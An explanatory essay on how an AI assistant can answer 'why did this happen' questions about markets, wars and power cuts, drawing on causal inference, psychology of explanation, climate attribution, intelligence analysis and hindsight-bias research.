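# How an AI assistant should answer questions about why a complex event happened

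## What a question about why an event happened is asking

People often ask AI assistants, the chat programs built on large language models, why a single complex event happened, such as a fall in share prices, a war or a power cut. Such an event has many causes, the record of it is incomplete, and a language model can produce a fluent account of it whether or not the account is true. Most of the useful concepts for answering these questions come from statisticians, philosophers and psychologists, who worked on such questions long before AI assistants existed.

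An assistant can answer a question such as "Why did markets fall today?" or "Why did the First World War begin?" in one of three ways. It can give one confident account, such as that shares fell because the central bank raised interest rates by more than traders expected. It can set out rival explanations, which are accounts of the same event that differ on which causes were at work or how much they mattered. For example, some historians attribute the war mainly to decisions in Berlin, while others attribute it to decisions in several capitals. Or it can say that nobody knows the cause. That may be the whole truth on a day when shares slid and no news came out. It fits the war less well, since historians know a great deal about the summer of 1914, but it fits parts of the subject, such as whether a general war would have come within a few years anyway.

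The right form depends on the evidence, but nobody can weigh it before settling what the question is about. A short "why" question leaves much of that open.

### Triggers, background conditions and counterfactuals

Lightning strikes a forest at the end of a dry summer, and the forest burns. The lightning is the trigger, the event that came shortly before the outcome and set it off. The dry wood and the oxygen in the air are background conditions, longer-standing circumstances without which the trigger would not have had its effect. Anyone who says that one of these things brought about the fire, or helped to, is making a causal claim.

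The usual way to check a causal claim is with a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if the lightning had not struck, the forest would not have burned that day. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, describe this as the "but-for" test. One event is a cause of another if the second would not have happened but for the first. The lightning passes this test, and so do the drought and the oxygen. The test often produces a very long list of causes, and it does not rank them.

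The test also misses some causes. In an example from the same paper, Alice comes home tanned after a trip to sunny Rome, and she has also been to a tanning salon. She would still be tanned if she had done only one of these, so neither passes the test, although together they clearly caused the tan. It is just as common in public life for too many causes to pass. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) gives the example of an election in which ten issues, alone or in combination, may each have moved more than 10,000 votes. If the margin was smaller than that, there could be ten true answers to what decided the result. Each cause also has earlier causes, with no obvious place to stop.

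### What a cause does, and what caused an outcome

The distinction that matters most here is between the effects of causes and the causes of effects. John Stuart Mill drew it in 1843 and thought the effects of causes "far more accessible to our study" (quoted in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, 2013). *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a trial that randomly assigns heart patients to have an operation or not. Researchers can compare the two groups to learn how much the operation raises the chance of survival, which is the effect of a cause. Whether Alice, who had the operation and lived, would have lived without it is a different question, about the cause of an effect.

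An example with invented numbers shows why the second question is harder. In this example, 70 of every 100 patients survive with the operation and 50 of every 100 survive without it. The operation raises survival by 20 percentage points, which answers the first question. The second question depends on how many of the 70 survivors would have died without the operation. About 50 of the same 100 patients would have lived without it, so it saved at least 20 of the 70. It could have saved many more, because it may also kill some patients who would otherwise have lived. If all 30 who died after the operation would have survived without it, then only 20 of the 70 survivors would have lived anyway, and the operation saved the other 50. The chance that it saved Alice is therefore between 20/70 and 50/70, or 29% and 71%. A bigger trial would not narrow this range, because no patient both has the operation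 and goes without it.

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, treat this kind of interval as normal for questions about individual cases. Extra information about the case can narrow the interval but in general cannot reduce it to a single value. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) extends the analysis to outcomes that come about in several stages, where the uncertainty at one stage carries over into the next. The start of a war is more like these outcomes than like the outcome of a single operation.

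Courts face the same gap between general and specific claims about causes. Dawid and Musio describe a case in which more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court would consider the general claim only for the highest dose, and in the two test cases it found that the women had not shown that Lipitor caused their diabetes.

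In *Why ask Why?*, Gelman and Imbens (2013) go further than Mill. They call "what happens if we do X?" a forward causal question and "what causes Y?" a reverse one, and they argue that a reverse question has no single well-defined answer in general, "even in a setting where all possible data are made available". A reverse question specifies an outcome but not a cause, and an outcome can have several causes. For example, one researcher may attribute taller people's higher earnings to childhood nutrition, which affects both height and productivity, and another to adult health. Both can be right, and which answer is more useful depends on what the asker wants it for.

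Gelman and Imbens disagree with researchers who have concluded that the search for causes of past outcomes is mere "cocktail party chatter". They argue that a why-question points to an anomaly, something that the current picture of the world gave no reason to expect. The anomaly suggests candidate causes, and each candidate can be turned into a forward question about its effects, which does have an answer. They quote the business statistician Kaiser Fung on a company whose sales suddenly drop. The executives ask why, and the analysts list possible causes (a disliked television advertisement, late coupons, emails that never arrived) and eliminate what they can. The analysts can then vary spending on each channel by region and measure each channel's effect on sales.

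This is good advice for an assistant. It can replace "Why did the market fall?" with "Did the interest-rate announcement push prices down, and roughly how far?", then ask the same about the next candidate. Some difficulty remains, though. Gelman and Imbens count a question about a named cause of a past event as a forward one, yet in Alice's case the cause is named and the answer could still be anywhere from 29% to 71%. Felton finds a similar limit in the claim that social media caused much of the decline in American teenagers' mental health since 2012. Trials in which individual volunteers quit for a few weeks measure an effect of a cause on a small scale, but this claim is about the cause of an effect, and Felton knows of no formal method for establishing such a claim about a trend across a whole population. That leaves informally ruling out the alternatives, which Felton thinks is still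 worth doing because each one ruled out makes it more likely that a large-scale change in social media use would have large effects.

### The contrast hidden in the question

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he famously answered, "because that's where the money is". His answer was true, but it explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, and the person wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly. The contrast of a why-question (philosophers also say "foil") is the unstated alternative that the person asking compares with what happened.

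In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, Miller (2017) warns against confusing the contrast with a counterfactual. A counterfactual is what would have happened without a particular cause, whereas a contrast is an alternative to the outcome being explained. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The reply "because she was hot" explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. In general, a cause that was equally present in the contrast case cannot explain the difference.

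The same why-question can imply different contrasts. Someone who asks "Why did shares fall today?" may want to know why they fell today rather than yesterday, why these shares fell rather than another country's, or why they fell rather than rose. Some philosophers hold that certain why-questions have no contrast. A student curious about the origins of a war may want the whole chain of events, which takes a longer answer.

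Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how people work out a contrast that nobody has stated. They split 200 people in the United States into four groups of about fifty and gave everyone the same fifteen short scenes. In one family of scenes, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The first group chose whether the questioner meant why Sally rather than Frank, why open the window rather than leave it shut, or why the window rather than the air conditioning. The other groups never saw the question. The second group read the scene up to the event and said what could happen next. The third and fourth groups also learned what happened. The third picked the alternative closest to the event, and the fourth said what could have happened instead.

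The answers of that last group predicted the contrast best. Across the 45 options, the share of people choosing an option as "what could have happened instead" correlated at 0.82 with the share choosing it as the questioner's meaning, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation was 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. One scene shows how knowing the outcome can change the contrast. Only Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning works better than the window, and the air outside is hotter than the air inside. Beforehand, Frank seems likely to act. Once the reader learns that Sally opened the window, it seems that she too wanted to cool the room, or to do Frank a favour, and the question becomes why she didn't use the air conditioning.

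Besch and Gerstenberg ran the same task on four language models, fifty times per scene. The most frequent choice matched the most frequent human choice in 12 of the 15 scenes for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Two much smaller models matched in 6 and 5, and guessing among three options would match in about 5. The models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, and stronger ones have appeared since, so these scores are weak evidence about a current assistant. The human result should stay relevant longer, but the scenes all concern one person's small action, with the possible contrasts supplied in advance, and nobody has run the experiment on wars or markets.

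Two historians who agree on every fact about the First World War could still explain it in almost completely different ways, depending on the contrast they have in mind. One might explain why it began in 1914 rather than in 1912, when the great powers got through a Balkan crisis without fighting each other. The same two alliance blocs faced each other in both years, so the alliances cannot be the main part of this explanation. The explanation has to include what was new in 1914: the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo, Austria-Hungary's decision to use it against Serbia, and Germany's promise of support. The other historian might explain why the fighting became a world war rather than a local one between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. The assassination matters much less here, since a local war would have had the same trigger. The main causes are instead the alliances, Russia's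 mobilisation, and the German plan to attack France through Belgium, which helped bring in Britain.

An assistant can infer the likeliest contrast from the wording, the earlier conversation and what would surprise someone who already knows the outcome. It can then state that contrast in the answer, usually in one clause, as in "The war came in 1914, and not in the earlier Balkan crisis, because ...". A reader who meant something else can then see the mismatch and say so. Stating the contrast also lets the reader see if the assistant has settled on one it has a coherent answer for, which Besch and Gerstenberg worry explainers in general may do. They recommend making the contrast explicit in conversations with chatbots.

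An assistant should ask the user to clarify only when the possible contrasts lead to different answers and the conversation doesn't show which one the user means. One example is "Why did my power go out?" If the neighbours still have power, the likely cause is a tripped breaker; if the whole district is dark, it is a fault on the network. The assistant doesn't know which situation applies, so it should ask. For a question about today's market, it can nearly always safely assume a contrast with an ordinary trading day, and a clarifying question would only be a nuisance.

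### Why one cause gets the name

Even with the contrast fixed, several causes usually remain, yet people still speak of "the" cause. Psychologists call this causal selection. *Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the standard finding with a forest fire. People name the lightning and leave out the oxygen, though they know the fire needed both. They pick the lightning because it was abnormal, a term that covers both unexpected events and violations of a rule. People prefer the abnormal cause when the outcome needed all the causes together. When each cause would have been enough alone, they tend to name the more normal one.

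Miller's survey describes the experiments behind this. In one, readers learned that a Mr Jones had died in a collision with a truck, and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who read that he had taken an unusual route home tended to imagine him taking his usual one, and those who read that he had left work early tended to imagine him leaving on time. In another, a man arrived home too late to save his wife after stopping at a bar and being delayed by traffic. Readers mostly imagined him not stopping at the bar, rather than the traffic being lighter. People prefer to imagine changes to things someone could have done differently, especially things they shouldn't have done. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) also reports a preference for changing actions over failures to act, and often later events over earlier ones.

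These habits make sense. Harding and colleagues argue that a good explanation gives the listener something to use. In one example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, who lives nearby in another thatched house, wonders whether to replace his roof. The thatch and the drought were both causes of the fire, but only hearing about the thatch helps him decide. They apply the same reasoning to an old example about a road death, which a physician attributes to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to the tall shrubs at the turning. Each describes part of the same chain of causes, for listeners with different decisions to make.

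None of this measures how much a cause mattered, as an experiment by Konuk and colleagues illustrates. Their 356 participants watched a player draw a coloured ball from each of three urns and win a game that required only two coloured balls. The chance of drawing a coloured ball was 5% in one urn, 50% in the second and 95% in the third. Each ball added one point, and the player would still have won if any one of the three had not been coloured. Participants nevertheless rated the ball from the 50% urn as more of a cause than either of the others. No simple sum or average of their ratings for single balls could reproduce their ratings for pairs, so people can see a combination such as "the drought and the wind" as a cause in its own right.

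An assistant that learned to write from human text will have picked up these habits of selection. "The market fell because of the jobs report" may only mean that the report was the day's surprise, but many readers will take it to mean that the report accounts for most of the fall. Calling the report the trigger avoids this misreading. Calling it "the main cause" requires evidence of how much of the fall it explains.

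### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence are right. Suppose an assistant makes many causal claims and gives each a 70% chance of being true. It is well calibrated if about 70% of them prove right, overconfident if far fewer do, and underconfident if far more do. Ten claims are too few to judge this, because even a perfectly calibrated assistant would get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time, and five or fewer about 15% of the time.

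An assistant can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. If interest rates caused three in ten market falls, an assistant that gave them a 30% chance of having caused each fall would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone work out what caused a particular fall.

Causal claims are also hard to calibrate, because calibration assumes that somebody eventually learns the answer. Dawid and Musio give the example of a woman they call Juanita, whose case was one of the test cases in the Lipitor suit. Before she takes the drug, a doctor can forecast whether she will develop diabetes and later find out if the forecast was right. Afterwards, everyone knows that she took the drug and fell ill. The only doubt is whether the drug caused the illness, and later events need not reveal that. Sometimes the cause is discovered, as when investigators of a power failure find the relay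 that tripped. For many questions about markets and wars, no such discovery will come, and people can check only the smaller factual claims on which the explanation rests.

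## Weighing rival explanations of a single event

Suppose a district loses power on a windy evening, and a resident asks an AI assistant why. The resident clearly wants to know why the lights went out rather than staying on as usual. The assistant now has to judge how likely each of several possible causes is.

### Listing the candidates and testing them

The assistant should list the possible causes before looking closely at any of them. For a power outage, the list might include a branch that fell on a power line, a fault at the substation, and sabotage. It should also include "something not yet known", because the true cause may be one that nobody has thought of.

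"No particular cause" also belongs on the list of possible explanations, at least for outcomes that go up and down all the time. If burglaries in a town happen independently and at a steady rate of four a week, the town will have seven or more in about one week in nine. A local newspaper could find a plausible reason for each of those weeks, even though nothing special happened in them.

The assistant should then ask what each explanation predicts that the others don't. A fallen branch, a substation fault and a saboteur would all cause a blackout, so the blackout alone doesn't distinguish between them. But a fallen branch should still be lying near the line, a substation fault should appear in the network company's logs, and a saboteur probably had to get through a fence.

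Timing, place and size can rule out some candidates quickly. If the wind picked up only after the lights went out, a branch it brought down didn't cut the power. If neighbouring districts with no wind lost power at the same moment, the cause probably lies in something they all share. A branch on a side street can't black out 40,000 homes on its own, so the explanation should also include whatever spread the failure.

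The last step is the but-for test. Suppose a branch did hit the line at 7.40, but the substation was already overheating and would have failed by 8.30. The branch explains why the power went off at 7.40 rather than 8.30, but not why the district spent the evening without power, since that would have happened anyway.

Some questions are too open for anyone to list the possible causes in advance. "What reduced this country's emissions?" is a reverse causal question with hundreds of possible answers. Change-point methods start from the outcome, searching a series of measurements for dates when its level or trend shifted. Researchers then look for events around those dates. One such search detected the economic damage that ETA's terrorism did in Spain, with no prior information about the violence. Researchers still have to test whether a particular event caused the shift, and they can only consider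 events that somebody recorded.

### How far new evidence should move the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of each explanation. To apply it, an assistant multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then scales the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose the assistant starts at 60% for the branch, 30% for a substation fault and 10% for sabotage, based on how often each has caused power cuts on windy evenings. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that exactly one of the three is the cause. The assistant then learns that the whole district went dark at the same instant. The chance of this is 20% if a branch was the cause, because a fallen branch usually takes out only a few streets, and 60% if the cause was either a substation fault or sabotage.

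| Explanation | Before | Chance of the evidence | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen branch | 60% | 0.2 | 0.12 | 33% |
| Substation fault | 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 | 50% |
| Sabotage | 10% | 0.6 | 0.06 | 17% |

The products add up to 0.36, and dividing each by 0.36 gives the last column.

Sabotage fits the new evidence as well as a substation fault does, and three times better than a fallen branch. It is still the least likely of the three, because it was so much less likely before the new evidence. An explanation can fit everything known about an event and still probably be false. This matters a great deal for language models, because they can write a story that fits the evidence for almost any cause.

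The sudden blackout also didn't help distinguish a substation fault from sabotage. The odds between them were three to one before it and still are, and more details about how suddenly the lights went out wouldn't change them. Only evidence that is more probable under one explanation than the other can do that. Suppose an engineer finds a cut padlock on the substation gate, and the chance of this is 50% if there was sabotage and 2% otherwise. The probability of sabotage then rises from 17% to 83%.

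An assistant will rarely have numbers this neat, but rough ones are enough to avoid the worst mistakes. The starting probabilities should reflect how often each kind of cause produces this kind of event, not how vivid the story is. Two news reports based on the same press release count as one piece of evidence. Nobody can say how probable the evidence would be under a cause that nobody has thought of, so the assistant should reserve some probability for "something not yet known", and more when every named candidate fits the evidence badly.

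### Why shares of the blame need not add up to 100%

The percentages in the table are the chances that each explanation is true, and they add up to 100% because only one explanation can be true. People also use percentages to say how much each of several causes contributed, as in "the flood was 60% due to the tide and 40% due to the rain", but those percentages often make no sense.

Suppose a high tide raises a river by 20 centimetres and heavy rain raises it by another 10. It makes sense to say that the tide caused two thirds of the rise. Now suppose the river wall stands 25 centimetres above the normal level, so the water pours over it and floods the town. Neither the tide nor the rain would have flooded the town alone. If each cause gets credit for what would not have happened without it, each gets 100% of the credit for the flood, and the shares add up to 200%.

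If the wall had instead been lower, only 5 centimetres above the normal level, either the tide or the rain alone would have been enough to cause the flood. Taking away just one of them would not have prevented it, so by the same reckoning each gets 0%, though together they caused the whole flood. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. Alice's tan from Rome and the salon was another example.

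An assistant can give each cause a share of a quantity, such as centimetres of water, when the causes' effects add up. For an event that either happened or didn't, it is better to say whether both causes were necessary or either would have been enough.

### Extreme weather, where the question gets a number

Climate scientists regularly quantify how much global warming contributed to a particular heatwave or drought. They typically run climate models many times with today's greenhouse gases and many times without the gases people have added, then compare how often such an event occurs.

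A hypothetical heatwave might have a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year now, and a 1 in 500 chance without warming. Warming has made it ten times as likely, and the attributable fraction is 1 − (1/500)/(1/50), or 0.9. Over 500 years, there would be about ten such heatwaves in today's climate and about one without warming, so nine of the ten are extra.

Someone who has lived through one of the ten heatwaves may want to know whether it was among the nine. The relevant number is the probability of necessity, the probability that the event would not have happened without the cause, given that both did happen. *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) gives two conditions under which this probability equals the attributable fraction. First, the two probabilities must differ only because of the warming, with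 no hidden factor behind both the warming and the heatwave. This holds automatically in a simulation, because the researchers set the greenhouse gases themselves. Second, warming must never prevent a heatwave that would otherwise have happened, a condition statisticians call monotonicity.

If warming sometimes prevents a heatwave, for example by shifting a wind pattern, then the probability of necessity is somewhere between 0.9 and 1 rather than exactly 0.9. Alice's operation had a range for the same reason, and its lower end, 29%, was the operation's attributable fraction. Her range was much wider because many patients survive without the operation, whereas very few heatwaves like this one happen without warming.

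Some American courts rely on the same arithmetic. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) describes a 2004 case in which women blamed silicone breast implants for their illnesses. The court required evidence that implants at least doubled the risk, because a doubled risk means a probability of necessity of at least 50%. This rule can miss real causes, because something that lowers the overall risk can still cause individual cases. In an example from the same paper, scaled up here to 200 people, everyone takes a drug. In one half, 40 people fall ill, and 10 would have fallen ill without the drug. In the other half, 10 fall ill, and 80 would have without it. The drug cuts illness overall from 90 cases to 50. Yet at least 30 of those 50 people would have stayed well without it, so the drug probably caused a case picked at random.

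The heatwave calculation also treats the two probabilities as known. Records contain few events this extreme, so researchers must assume a shape for the tail of the distribution, the part that covers the rarest temperatures. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) is about how much the answer depends on that choice. The uncertainty can be very large. Hannart and colleagues reworked an early study of the European summer of 2003, which estimated that such heat would occur once in 100 to 1,000 years with warming and once in 350 to 2,500 years without it. They picked 125 and 1,250 years from these ranges for illustration, which again gives a fraction of 0.9, but the ranges overlap and other choices would give very different fractions.

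A high-pressure system that trapped hot air over the region may have been just as necessary to the 2003 heatwave as warming was, so an attributable fraction of 0.9 does not mean that warming supplied 90% of the heat or that the other causes share the remaining 10%. Warming was also unlikely to be enough by itself. Hannart and colleagues calculated a probability of sufficiency of only 0.7%, which is the chance that adding warming to a year with neither warming nor the heatwave would have produced the heatwave. They point out that some people hear "warming caused the heatwave" as a claim that warming was necessary and others as a claim that it was sufficient. In this case the first claim is probably true and the second is almost certainly false.

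The answer also depends on the definition of the event. If the question is why Europe had at least one such summer in 200 years, rather than why it had one in 2003 in particular, both probabilities come out at about 0.8. (This assumes for simplicity that the chance of such a summer was the same in each of those years.)

For example, a heatwave took much of southeastern Australia above 40°C on 7–9 January 2026. World Weather Attribution, an international group of climate scientists, found that climate change had made it five times more likely. According to 21st Century Weather's *Climate change made Australian heatwave five times more likely*, such heat now comes about once every 5 years instead of once every 25, which gives an attributable fraction of 0.8. Warming also made the heatwave about 1.6°C hotter. La Niña, a natural climate pattern that usually brings eastern Australia cooler summers,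 lowered the peak temperatures by 0.3 to 0.5°C, as Hedgman reported in *Human-induced climate change intensifying Australian heatwaves*. Dividing the net effect of these two causes into shares would give warming more than 100% and La Niña a negative share.

The contrast in such a figure is easy to miss, as Europe's heatwave of June 2026 shows. *Europe's heat wave set records for all-time highs* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reported that climate change had made daytime heat of this kind 10 times more likely and the overnight extremes 100 times more likely. Both figures compare 2026 with 2003, when the world had already warmed a good deal, so they understate the effect of all human-caused warming. The scientists called the heatwave "virtually impossible" without that warming, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). An assistant that quotes either figure should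 say that the comparison is with 2003.

Different measures of the same event can differ just as much. ClimaMeter (2026), a project that studies extreme weather, estimated that climate change made Europe's summer drought of 2026 about three times more likely, which gives an attributable fraction of about 0.67, but attributed only 10% of the damage to it. Both figures can be right, because a slightly milder drought could have done most of the same damage. LSCE's *Climate change amplified the exceptional March 2026 North America heatwave* (2026) describes how researchers used ClimaMeter's method to compare weather patterns like the one behind that heatwave from 1950–1987 with similar patterns from 1988–2025, rather than count heatwaves in two simulated climates. This comparison shows how much climate change intensified the heat under a given weather pattern, but not whether it made the pattern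 more common.

All these methods need either a good simulation of the event or plenty of similar events. Nobody can rerun the summer of 1914 a thousand times with and without the assassination in Sarajevo, so an assistant that says the assassination was "70% responsible" for the war is making up a number.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts often have to choose between explanations without a simulation or good statistics. Their best-known method for this is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed for American intelligence. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer calls it "a surprisingly effective, proven process".

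The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates, one row at a time, how consistent the evidence is with each hypothesis. The analyst discards evidence that is equally consistent with all the hypotheses, adds up the inconsistencies in each column, and provisionally prefers the hypothesis with the fewest. The analyst then checks whether reading a few key items differently would change the conclusion, reports the conclusion, and lists future events that would count for or against it.

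Much of this is good practice, and working along the rows makes the analyst ask what each hypothesis predicts. The scoring is harder to defend, because it counts only the inconsistencies. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives the example of a hypothesis that is highly consistent with four pieces of evidence and highly inconsistent with a fifth, yet loses to one that is slightly consistent with one piece, slightly inconsistent with another and neutral on the rest. The method also has no step for how likely each hypothesis was at the start, so in the power-cut example it would leave out the fact that sabotage is rare.

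Mandel and colleagues tested the method on fifty British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. They randomly chose half to learn and use it, while the other half worked however they liked. Every analyst judged which of four tribes a detained man belonged to. The analysts knew how common each tribe was and how common each of twelve characteristics was within it, so the researchers could calculate the right probabilities with Bayes' rule, treating the characteristics as independent.

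The analysts who used the method were off by 26 percentage points on average, and the others by 21. Random numbers would have been off by 33. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the method does harm, but it gives no sign that it helps. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the same analysts used their information and found that those using the method were less likely to consider how common each tribe was.

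Analysts who used the method were, however, much better at rating which characteristics were useful for telling the tribes apart. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 in the other group, but they didn't turn this into better probabilities. An assistant could sensibly use the table to find the evidence that separates the explanations, then ignore the scoring and combine that evidence with the starting probabilities.

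The most useful result for an assistant may be that both groups gave probabilities that added up to too much. The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% among the analysts who used the method and 154% among the rest. When the question was only whether he came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the totals were close to 100%. People who judge several explanations one at a time tend to give each one too high a probability. Adjusting each analyst's four numbers to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%, and averaging all fifty analysts' adjusted numbers brought the total reduction to 61%. An assistant can at least adjust its own probabilities to add up to 100% whenever only one of its explanations can be true.

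This is one small experiment on an artificial task that supplied all the statistics. Real intelligence problems are messier, and a method for organising evidence might be more useful there. Mandel and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which the method reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) among non-analysts but had no effect on analysts.

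### Knowing how it ended

Anyone explaining a past event already knows the outcome, and this can distort how they weigh the explanations from the start. The classic evidence is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). Participants read about 150 words on a little-known event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage gave both sides some advantages and stopped before the end. One group learned nothing more. Four other groups each received a different outcome presented as true, so three of the four had false information. Everyone then used the passage to estimate how likely each outcome had been.

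People who believed the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57% on average, compared with 34% among those who didn't know the outcome. People who believed the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, learning an outcome made it seem more likely. The increases ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8.

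The outcome people believed also affected how relevant they found particular facts. One was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a scale of one to seven, people who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

Some of this could be reasonable, since an outcome is evidence about how strong each side was. But Fischhoff asked new participants to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and their estimates for it were still 9.2 points too high. When others had to guess the answers of students who didn't know the outcome, the gap was 8.7 points. Both groups either didn't notice the effect of knowing the outcome or couldn't undo it.

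Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the "as if you didn't know" version with 890 people and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, though an exploratory analysis of all the comparisons together gave a small effect of 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a catalogue entry on replications of the study, lists another failed replication from 2024, but its result is worded almost identically to the Brazilian one and may come from the same data. The effect on this task may therefore be much smaller than the 1975 figures. The evidence for hindsight bias in general is stronger, because researchers have also found it in many other experiments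 and in real settings such as medical diagnosis and court judgments.

Fischhoff reviewed that research in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) and concluded that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might. Researchers can test whether language models show the same bias by giving them invented outcomes. Whether or not they do, an assistant can look for forecasts, letters and news reports from before the event. If most forecasters expected the opposite outcome, an explanation that makes the actual one look inevitable probably leaves something out.

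## Explaining a day's move in the stock market

Financial reporters explain the stock market's move every trading day, and an AI assistant that looks up why shares fell will mostly find their explanations. How much it should trust them depends on how often a day's move has an identifiable cause.

### How often reporters can name a cause

*What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2021, revised 2025) examines newspaper reports on 8,049 "jumps", or unusually large daily moves, in 19 national stock markets. For the United States, a jump was a rise or fall of at least 2.5%. There were 1,179 between 1900 and 2023, or about one trading day in 29.

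More than 45 trained readers, many of them students, read the newspaper reports published before the market next opened. They recorded the main cause each journalist gave, using 17 categories such as monetary policy, company earnings and "unknown or no explanation", and scored how confident the journalist sounded. Most US jumps got eight to ten readings across four to six newspapers.

The newspapers identified no cause for 17% of the US jumps. This share has fallen from about 35% to about 10% over the past 90 years in both the United States and the United Kingdom. Baker and colleagues suggest that the share fell because economic statistics improved, companies became more open, information travelled faster and financial reporting became more professional.

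Smaller moves are harder to explain. Between 1945 and 2019, about 10% of reports on US jumps offered no explanation, compared with 17% for moves between 2% and 2.5%. On days without a jump, which are nearly all trading days, the figure was 43% in a small random sample.

These figures reflect what journalists wrote, which may differ from what moved prices. Newspapers can also disagree about the cause. When US shares rose 5% on 26 December 2018, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that traders were "scratching their heads", the *New York Times* credited strong holiday shopping, and the *Los Angeles Times* offered three explanations.

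Baker and colleagues checked the newspapers' explanations against other facts. Jumps that newspapers attributed to monetary policy were much more common on the day of a Federal Reserve meeting or the day after, and jumps they attributed to elections were more common after federal elections. But reporters know these dates too, so they might have blamed the Federal Reserve simply because it had just met. Comparing industries was a better check. If a newspaper's explanation implied that certain industries' shares should have moved more than others, they generally had. Jumps with a clear explanation also tended to happen abruptly, with much of the day's move in a single 15-minute interval, as one would expect if news had caused them. Baker and colleagues can't rule out some bias in the coverage, but on average the explanations for large moves seem to contain real information.

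### How much of the movement comes from news

Identifying a cause of a day's move doesn't show how much of the move it explains. In *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1989), Cutler, Poterba and Summers found it hard to attribute more than a third of the variance in US stock returns to economic news, and many of the largest one-day moves came on days without major news. In *What Moves Markets?* (2022), Kerssenfischer and Schmeling put the proportion attributable to news at about half.

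The studies' results differ partly because they counted different things as news. Kerssenfischer and Schmeling point out that most earlier research looked only at regular economic releases, such as inflation figures. Their list includes more than 70,000 of these, along with more than 10,000 bond auctions, 7,000 central bank announcements and 1,000 unscheduled events such as election results, wars and credit downgrades. They also timed the news to within minutes, which makes its effect easier to see than it would be in a whole day's or month's return. The 17% figure from Baker and colleagues is instead a share of days, so a day counts as explained even if the cause given in the newspaper was behind only part of the move.

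Kerssenfischer and Schmeling used prices of American and euro-area shares and bonds at 15-minute intervals, going back to 2002. They picked out the kinds of news that regularly make prices move more than usual, then counted as explained any movement from 15 minutes before such news to 30 minutes after it. These windows contained between 41% and 53% of all movement, depending on the market.

One example is the yield on ten-year German government bonds on 7 October 2011. At 2.30 p.m. the American jobs report came out, and the yield jumped by more than 0.05 percentage points within a few minutes. Around 6 p.m. the rating agency Fitch downgraded Italy and Spain, and the yield dropped by about as much as it had risen since the start of trading. More than 80% of that day's movement happened in the windows around news.

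A sharp move within minutes of a jobs report, after hours of calm, is good evidence that the report caused it, because such an exact coincidence is unlikely. But prices would have moved a little in those minutes anyway, so Kerssenfischer and Schmeling call it a strong assumption that the news caused all of the movement. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Important news came out in about 8% of the 15-minute intervals, so the 45-minute windows around the news covered at most 24% of the time. Suppose they covered the full 24% and contained 50% of the movement, with the other 50% spread over the remaining 76% of the time. At that calmer rate, the windows would have contained about 16% of the movement without any news, so the news would account for only about 34%.

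A narrow window also can't separate two pieces of news that came out together, and it misses causes that act slowly, such as a law that becomes more likely to pass over several weeks. It doesn't show why prices reacted either. The news may have changed what the companies were worth, or set off a wave of trading that had little to do with their worth.

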